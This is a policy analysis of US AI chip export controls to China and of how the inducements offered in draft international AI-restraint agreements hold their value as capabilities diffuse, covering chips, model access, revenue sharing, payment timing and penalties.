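Since 2022, American limits on AI chips have worked much like the old computer thresholds. Nvidia and other companies cannot freely sell China chips above a set level of performance. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules. In the summer of 2025, Washington temporarily allowed its sale, and Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them. Beijing then told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia halted production and the chips sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

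In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had newer chips that remained banned. The rule that followed in January, described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), capped shipments to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers. A third party had to test each product in the United States, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

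Few of the chips reached their buyers. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any, and the companies had pulled back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* describes the situation in November 2026, based on unnamed sources.

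| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Cleared by Washington for ten companies | up to 750,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval | about 600,000 |

Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China under licence in the quarter that ended on October 25. It did not say how many were H200s. On the grey market, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000, or a little over $110,000 a chip. At that price, the revenue would represent more than 20,000 chips. Nvidia's own prices were presumably much lower, which would mean it sold more.

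On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a week after the resignation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, and a day after a new American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept the chips by then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). So Nvidia's decision does not explain why the 600,000 chips were stuck, but it makes their delivery less likely.

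### Why Beijing held back

Beijing has not given a full public explanation, and reports offer several. One is that it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that local companies had yet to match the H200, and that officials were considering a rule requiring buyers to take a set proportion of domestic chips with each purchase. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers of foreign chips for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. This suggests industrial policy, since Beijing was allowing foreign chips for the task where they were probably hardest to replace.

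Another explanation is fear of sabotage or surveillance. Each H200 must pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities. The worry is reasonable, given earlier reports that Washington was adding tracking devices to AI hardware bound for China. But it would apply equally to chips used for training and chips used for running models. It also doesn't fit easily with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent's orders for more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, unless the Chinese government also objects to those cards or trusts them because they don't pass through the United States.

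The American terms may also have put Beijing off. Engadget says that changes on the American side triggered the guidance to companies, but could not say what they were. An offer with a tariff, a volume cap and buyer checks is worth less than an open sale, and Washington could withdraw it. But delivered chips keep working after sales stop, so a buyer that expected a cut-off would normally stock up rather than refuse. Beijing's decision to leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong makes more sense if Beijing was protecting a market for Chinese chipmakers, who need customers while their products are still worse.

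Chinese companies wanted the chips that their government refused. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, and servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, sold for more than 20 million yuan. When the United States restricted remote access, the president of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The government's reservation price was higher than the companies', so incumbents could badly misjudge a state's willingness to sign if they infer it from what its companies would pay.

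Some Chinese companies could already use American chips through smugglers or foreign data centres. The Indian Express also reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. A domestic chip as good as the H200 was expected but not yet available. Beijing gave up useful hardware in the meantime, which suggests that it valued the expected chip partly because no foreign government could cut off the supply.

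The refusal may also bring that chip closer by sending money and orders to domestic manufacturers. The state could therefore influence the diffusion date, which the earlier examples treated as outside its control. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for independence. On that account, expected Chinese competition helped to produce a better American offer, which supports the leverage claim. It is hard to know how much it contributed, because the offer also followed trade talks and months of lobbying by Nvidia.

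China refused chips that some drafts of an AI agreement would offer in exchange for restraint. It did not refuse restraint itself, because Washington never made the chips conditional on a promise to limit AI. The case shows that even chips a state's companies badly want may win few concessions from a government that wants to make its own. It does not show what Beijing would do if the chips came with fewer conditions, or if the United States accepted limits as well.

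Few other excluded states were in a position to refuse in the same way. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) argued that American leverage over countries such as the Gulf states depended on the lack of another supplier, because China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself, but warned that this might not last. Saudi Arabia had responded to American restrictions by expanding its joint ventures with Chinese technology companies and investing $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup. These moves prepared it for a future in which China has chips to spare, but gave it no substitute for American chips at the time. Brazil had the same kind of expected alternative for the newest HIV drugs, and it did little to help.

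## Which offers in draft AI agreements keep their value when diffusion is expected?

An offer keeps its value if the excluded state could not get the same thing by staying out of the agreement and waiting. Two drafts are detailed enough to test this way: Finke's plan for a temporary cap on training compute, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both would bind the United States and China as well as states without frontier AI.

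### How the drafts end

Finke's cap lasts five years and can be extended by two. The parties must agree on conditions for raising the cap, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Once these conditions are met, the cap rises in steps. A party must give four months' notice to withdraw, a period based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. This is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of a sample of 86 international agreements.

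Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift their restrictions once AI is safe enough. Signs of that might include a long record of solving problems in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. But these conditions appear only in their discussion of the plan. The treaty text sets an unlimited duration, so no member could claim release by showing that the conditions had been met.

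| End term | Kind of promise | What happens to it if the capability spreads first |
|---|---|---|
| Finke: the cap ends after five years | Restraint sunset with a date | Usually gains value, with an exception discussed below |
| Finke: the limit rises once agreed conditions hold | Restraint sunset with a condition | Gains value, but the other parties must accept the conditions |
| Finke: withdrawal on four months' notice | Early exit from restraint | Gains value, because the state has more to gain by leaving |
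| Scher and colleagues: restrictions end when AI is safe | Restraint sunset with no date | Gains value, but the state has no right to it |
| Scher and colleagues: outsiders get no AI chips until they join | Denial sunset that the state can trigger by joining | Survives the spread of models, but not the rise of a rival chip supplier |
| Belfield: chip sales resume once a state meets safety rules | Denial sunset with a condition | The same |

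The exception arises because a compute cap restricts one means of getting a capability, not the capability itself. Finke assumes a cap of roughly the compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, with no limits on research. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap in year five would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. A state that could afford that run would have gone well beyond today's models without breaking the cap. It would gain little when the cap ended unless it wanted still more advanced models.

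Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. If research kept cutting the compute needed by the same factor of three a year, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months, which is one reason their draft also restricts research. With research restricted, the limits would continue to bind, so release from them would remain valuable. But they expect the halt could last for decades. On the earlier figures, a state that expects the capability soon values a release in year five at 61, one in year twenty at 14 and one in year thirty at 5.

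Tying the end of a limit to a safety condition makes the end date hard to predict. Finke notes that companies with a financial stake would work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, while other actors might try to keep the agreement in force. In a test he describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have raised the limit too early, while one that waited for the second could have held a state to the limit much longer than it had planned for.

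Withdrawal terms also affect how far a state can trust promised benefits. If a year's use of the capability is worth 10, a state that gives notice as soon as the benefits stop loses four months' use, or about 3, under Finke's terms and a full year's use, or 10, under the terms of Scher and colleagues. The latter terms also require the state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so it would have to rebuild them after leaving.

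### Chips and supervised compute

Scher and colleagues would let only members operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A member would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) in a monitored facility, where it could run existing models and develop specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

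An offer of supervised chips keeps its value when models diffuse, because a state needs chips to run the models it downloads. If anything, better open models make the chips more useful. The value of the offer also depends on whether the agreement would go ahead without the state. Suppose ordinary use of the chips is worth 6 a year to a state, and supervision reduces that value by 1 through delays and lost secrecy. If the agreement would go ahead without the state, refusing means losing the chips, so joining is worth 5 a year. If the agreement would collapse, the state could refuse and keep buying chips freely, so joining would leave it 1 a year worse off. Supervised compute could therefore be a strong inducement for Kenya, which the others could leave out, but no inducement for China if the agreement would collapse without it.

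Clare and colleagues warn that leading states could put new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease them in exchange for an agreement that mainly preserves their lead. Kenya might sign on those terms and still see the offer as the return of something it already had. Its resentment would matter when the agreement came up for renewal or inspectors needed its help.

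The way a state receives compute also affects its value. Clare and colleagues note that a cloud provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. This lets incumbents link access to compliance, but it also lets them cut the state off during an unrelated dispute. A pool owned by many states, like those physicists built at CERN, would be harder for one government to switch off. Chips on the state's own territory would be safer still, but under the terms of Scher and colleagues the state must give them up if it leaves the agreement, which makes them closer to a lease. Chips are also of limited use to a state that lacks engineers, data or reliable electricity.

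### Access to models

Access to the leaders' models is among the offers that diffusion weakens most. Clare and colleagues report that by January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that Meta's open model Llama 2 had been downloaded hundreds of millions of times across more than 150 countries.

The incumbents can still offer a head start. If an open model matches each closed one after seven months, access to the closed one gives the state seven months of extra use. If that use is worth 10 a year, the head start is worth about 6 for each capability. In the earlier example, the same state wanted at least 45 for ten years of restraint.

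Access to the best closed models would be worth more under a treaty that worked, because a state might wait a long time for an open equivalent if developers could no longer train models that good. But the draft by Scher and colleagues does not promise members this access. Its technical body could test the models members train, and other members could use them only if the owner agreed.

Cheaper access keeps some value even after a model has spread. Clare and colleagues calculated that moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a million tokens (pieces of text) in and a million out, cost $18 a month. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly, so a discount agreed now may soon be worth little. Networks and power supplies would keep their value longer, because about a third of the world's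 population lacks reliable internet access and open models don't provide it.

However, incumbents may struggle to use infrastructure as a bargaining tool. Clare and colleagues recommend funding it immediately because it is useful, carries little risk, and could help leading states win a larger share of new markets. A government that would build the networks anyway to win customers cannot credibly threaten to withhold them from a state that refuses to sign.

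### A share of the money

Offers of money keep their value when diffusion is expected, because money does not diffuse. Clare and colleagues suggest that recipients may also prefer money to goods or services of the same value, because they can spend it on whatever they need. They describe several ways to share revenue, including larger foreign aid budgets funded by taxes on AI profits and a Windfall Clause, under which companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold.

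The main difficulty is that the money may not arrive. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Clare and colleagues also think companies have little incentive to share profits on a large scale, and note reports that OpenAI planned to abandon its original cap on investors' returns.

Another weakness of paying for restraint with a share of AI profits is that the share may shrink when the capability spreads, because open models compete with closed ones and push down prices. Suppose a state's share is worth 8 a year while a few companies control the capability, and 3 a year after open models catch up. The state would first receive 8 a year for giving up something it could not have had, then 3 a year for giving up something worth 10. It would have good reason to take the payments early and leave the agreement later.

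The incumbents could avoid this by promising fixed sums, or the payments described earlier that begin when an open model passes an agreed test. A fund could also hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, which Clare and colleagues discuss as an extension of an existing proposal for AI bonds. If the fund owned the shares from the day of signing, the incumbents would have less opportunity to break their promise. The dividends would still fall if competition cut profits, so the fund would be better suited to a state that fears being left behind than to one that expects to catch up.

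### Protection

Help against AI misuse can become more valuable as capabilities spread, because attackers get them too. Clare and colleagues mention AI tools that help defend computer networks, and systems that look for signs of new diseases in public health data. Suppose such help is worth 2 a year to a state before a dangerous capability spreads and 6 a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, its present value is 20 if the capability never spreads, 35 if it spreads in ten years and 53 if it spreads in two.

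But a state may not have to sign anything to get this help. An attack on one country's networks can spread to others, so the incumbents have their own reasons to protect outsiders. Clare and colleagues give a parallel from space, where the United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. Sharing defensive tools with everyone would make the world safer but give nobody a reason to accept restraint. The incumbents could reserve more demanding help, such as expert teams who respond to attacks, for members.

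That help may also be the hardest to give. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) examines US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety during the Cold War. The United States shared basic techniques between 1961 and 1963, but more complex techniques require close cooperation, because scientists have to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets. An incumbent could publish a tool that finds software flaws, but helping a foreign power company redesign its network would require trust on both sides.

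Diffusion also cannot supply a security guarantee. American guarantees helped persuade allies to do without nuclear weapons, as the section on nuclear bargains described. Their value as an inducement for AI restraint depends on whether a state already has one. Japan and Germany do, so Washington could use their alliances as leverage only by threatening to end them. A state without a guarantee might gain a great deal from one, but the incumbent would take on a duty to fight, which could be a far greater burden than supplying chips. A guarantee against AI-enabled attacks would also be hard to write, because the parties would have to agree on who was behind an attack and how serious it had to be.

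### A say in setting the limits

Membership can also give a state some control over the rules, which it could not get by waiting for a model to spread. Clare and colleagues cite a UN report on seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

Scher and colleagues offer most members of their agreement very little control. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could amend it by its own consensus. Other members could recommend changes, which the council would not have to adopt, and could attend a review conference every three years. The council might admit states with significant power or particular influence over AI development, so a country that makes important chip equipment would have a better chance of joining the council than Kenya. The argument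 for this design is that a large council might take months to respond to a new training method.

Finke's plan gives a state more control because the parties must agree on the conditions and on any extension. On the earlier figures, the right to refuse a two-year extension is worth up to 11 to a state that expects to have the capability in two years, but nothing if the parties were never going to extend.

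An excluded state should check what it would have a vote on. A vote on extending its own duty lets it leave on time, but a state that cares about its rank may prefer a vote on relaxing the cap for everyone, which lets it delay the leaders. Some conditions implicitly give one country a veto. Finke gives the example of a rule that restrictions end only after a joint international AI project exists and a particular state has joined it. That state could keep everyone else under the restrictions by staying out of the project.

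### Sharing discoveries instead of cash

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines an offer in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the race. In the model, two states build up knowledge through research at an uncertain pace. Each advance brings some benefit, but a new technology may also harm both states. The first to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage and the other suffers a loss. In each period, a state can share some of what it has learned.

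A lump sum does not stop the race, because the laggard can take the money and continue. Regular payments also fail, for the reason Spaniel gives in nuclear bargaining. The leader can stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to threaten a race.

Sharing discoveries solves the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both states have a reason to continue. They also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager show that such a deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

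If small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind not to compete. If small advances are worth more and the prize for coming first is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards for leading are high, the states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

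Stafford and Trager do not list uncontrolled diffusion among the main features of their model, and adding it would change the results. A laggard that can copy the leader keeps some ability to race whether or not the leader shares anything, so regular payments might work after all, for the reason given in the section on refusal. But diffusion also reduces what the leader has to offer. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If open models catch up within four to eight months, year-old research would be worth little, and the leader would have to share more recent and more sensitive work. Fast diffusion could also make the gap too small for a deal.

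Clare and colleagues warn that sharing technology can make a race more likely. They cite work by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, which suggests that shared technology might improve a laggard's chances enough for it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Stafford and Trager support their argument with the history of the NPT. They think help with civil nuclear power was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to give up the bomb, though they accept that American alliances also kept the number of nuclear states low. Offers of nuclear technology hold their value better than offers of AI, however, because a state cannot download a reactor. Their model also fits China much better than Kenya. Kenya is not in the race, so it cannot protect itself by maintaining a threat to race, and would have to rely on deposits or early delivery instead.

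### Paying early or in instalments

An excluded state that doubts the incumbents' promises will want to be paid early, and the incumbents, who doubt its promises too, will want to pay late. In the refusal section's example, the state expects the capability in two years, values it at 10 a year, and promises to do without it until year ten. The two sides agree on a price of 56 in today's money. The table compares three payment schedules to show how much the timing matters, assuming that the state loses nothing else by leaving.

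| Schedule | Value paid before the capability arrives | Yearly payment from year two | What the state gains by leaving in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at signing | 56 | 0 | 10 a year |
| Equal instalments over ten years | 16 | 8.9 | 1.1 a year |
| 2.5 a year for two years, then 11.5 a year | 4.5 | 11.5 | Nothing; it loses 1.5 a year |

Equal instalments fail in year two. By then the state has received 16 without giving anything up, and the remaining payments are worth less to it than the capability. Under the third schedule, the state does better by staying in the agreement every year, and the incumbents risk only 4.5 before its restraint begins to matter.

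This protection requires the state to trust the incumbents to make most of the payments later, so the state could ask for a deposit, as the refusal section suggested. Both sides also need a way to check compliance before each payment, because a state whose cheating goes undetected would still collect its instalments.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that leaves room for giving other states a small benefit early. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information. In the second stage, before anyone accepted the full set of limits, governments would create pools of resources to share the benefits of AI with other nations. Excluded states could then see whether the leaders deliver what they promise. The risk of moving in stages is that developers continue to publish models in the meantime, so by the last stage the states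 would be offering benefits in return for restraint on capabilities that had already spread.

### Moving the sunset forward

If the average wait for diffusion is two years, moving a denial sunset from year five to year one raises its value to the state from 0.8 to 9.1, based on the figures in the section on sunsets.

The incumbents pay for this, especially if they have misjudged diffusion. Suppose they lose 15 for every year the state has the capability.

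| Release date | Cost if the average wait for diffusion is two years | Cost if it is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 14 | 61 |
| Year 5 | 1 | 28 |

An incumbent that promises release in year one because it expects fast diffusion could lose more than four times as much as it planned. Early release of a capability that helps people build pathogens would also defeat the purpose of the agreement. Early release is better suited to things that incumbents withhold for commercial or strategic reasons, such as general-purpose models or ordinary chips.

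Incumbents could avoid guessing the diffusion date by giving members access to each model a fixed time after launch, such as three months. If open models take four to eight months to catch up, members would get each model one to five months before an open equivalent. Companies would lose some revenue from exclusive early access, and they would have more customers who might try to copy the model.

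Moving a restraint's sunset forward in the same way makes no sense for the incumbents. If the state's duty ends in year one and the capability arrives in year two, the state has given up nothing, so the incumbents should offer nothing in return. They need the duty to last well beyond the expected arrival. The state would gladly accept a duty that ends before it has any effect, particularly in exchange for chips.

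### Promising delivery as well as permission

When a restraint sunset arrives, the state is allowed to use the capability if it can get it. Incumbents could also promise to deliver something on that date. As the section on sunsets showed, a promise to supply the capability itself adds 18 to the value of a year-five sunset if the average wait for diffusion is ten years, but less than 1 if it is two years. Such a promise therefore insures the state against slow diffusion, and a state that is confident of catching up should not give up much for it.

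Delivering the means to use a capability is more widely useful. Even a state that already has a model's weights may need a large data centre to use it fully. Finke's figures suggest that building one takes four to twelve months once the chips are available. If construction begins only at the sunset, the state loses between 2 and 6 of the 61 that the release was worth. If it has to wait two years for chips, it loses 11 even if everything else is ready. An incumbent could spare the state these losses by having the data centre running on the day of release.

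How much the incumbents lose depends on what they deliver. If diffusion never came, they would lose 91 by giving the state the capability in year five, assuming a loss of 15 a year. They would lose much less by delivering a data centre for ordinary uses, but it would also let the state use dangerous models sooner and at a larger scale. They could try to limit this with chips that accept only approved uses, and the state would then have to decide whether a supervised data centre was worth a five-year wait.

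What is promised may be out of date when it arrives. A chip that is valuable in 2026 might be of little use in 2031, much as the American computer export limits of 1996 were soon out of date. Such a promise should therefore refer to the best chips on sale at the time of delivery, or to a fixed share of the incumbents' own computing power. Incumbents will be reluctant to promise a share of something whose future size they cannot predict.

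### Penalties for refusing

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, but their agreement would combine benefits with pressure on states that stay out. Export controls would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from those states. If a state worked towards superintelligence, members could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets and ban visas. As a last resort, they could sabotage or destroy the facilities used for that work.

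Penalties reduce what the state gets without a deal, so it will accept a smaller offer in return for restraint. In the example above, if using the capability outside the agreement brought penalties worth 4 a year, the state would gain only 6 a year by refusing, and it would accept 27 instead of 45.

The timing of penalties affects bargaining too. A state that benefits from diffusion while talks continue can avoid a penalty for refusal by continuing to negotiate. In the second section's model, a state that expects the capability in two years gets 77 out of 100. If the incumbents could impose a penalty of 20 on it during the talks without harming themselves, its share would fall to 67. Sanctions usually hurt both sides, though. If the incumbents also lost 10, the state would get 72. An incumbent that does not want to penalise a state during negotiations needs a deadline after which continued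 delay counts as refusal.

There is a reasonable case for penalties, because a state outside the agreement benefits from other countries' restraint and puts them all at risk if it builds a dangerous system. Without some penalty for staying out, every state would prefer to stay out while the others sign. Scher and colleagues would also limit the most drastic measures. Members could use them only when there was credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and would have to explain their purpose publicly, state the conditions for ending them, and stop once the threat had passed.

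Excluded states may still see the system as unfair. Their complaint is weaker when the leading states accept the same cap on training, as they do in both drafts, and stronger when only two governments can change the rules or decide whether a penalty was justified. Scher and colleagues' draft lets inspectors treat data centres differently, partly to protect military secrets, and they acknowledge that this could hurt the agreement if states consider it unfair. Clare and colleagues point to the NPT, whose unequal restrictions have become more contentious over time even though they made the world safer.

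Penalties can fail even when they are severe. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Finke assumes that members could not halt one another's AI development and that breaking the agreement would mainly damage a state's reputation. If so, major powers would have little to fear from refusing, and most of the pressure would fall on states that already depended on trade with them.

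Penalties may also bring the diffusion date forward by encouraging a state to develop its own supply. Suppose a state expects the capability in year eight and would accept a payment of 8 to do without it until year ten. Incumbents then threaten a penalty worth 5 for each year that it uses the capability without signing. If the expected date stays the same, the payment it would accept falls to 4. But if the state invests in its own industry and now expects the capability in year five, it will want 12, which is more than it wanted before the threat.

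Withholding chips is the penalty most likely to have this effect, because it gives domestic chipmakers customers who cannot buy better products abroad. China's handling of the H200 suggests that some governments want a protected market enough to create one themselves. The danger is smaller for most countries, which have no chip industry to protect and would have to turn to China. Asset freezes and visa bans do not create a protected market, but they mainly hurt officials and travellers and do less to slow a data centre.
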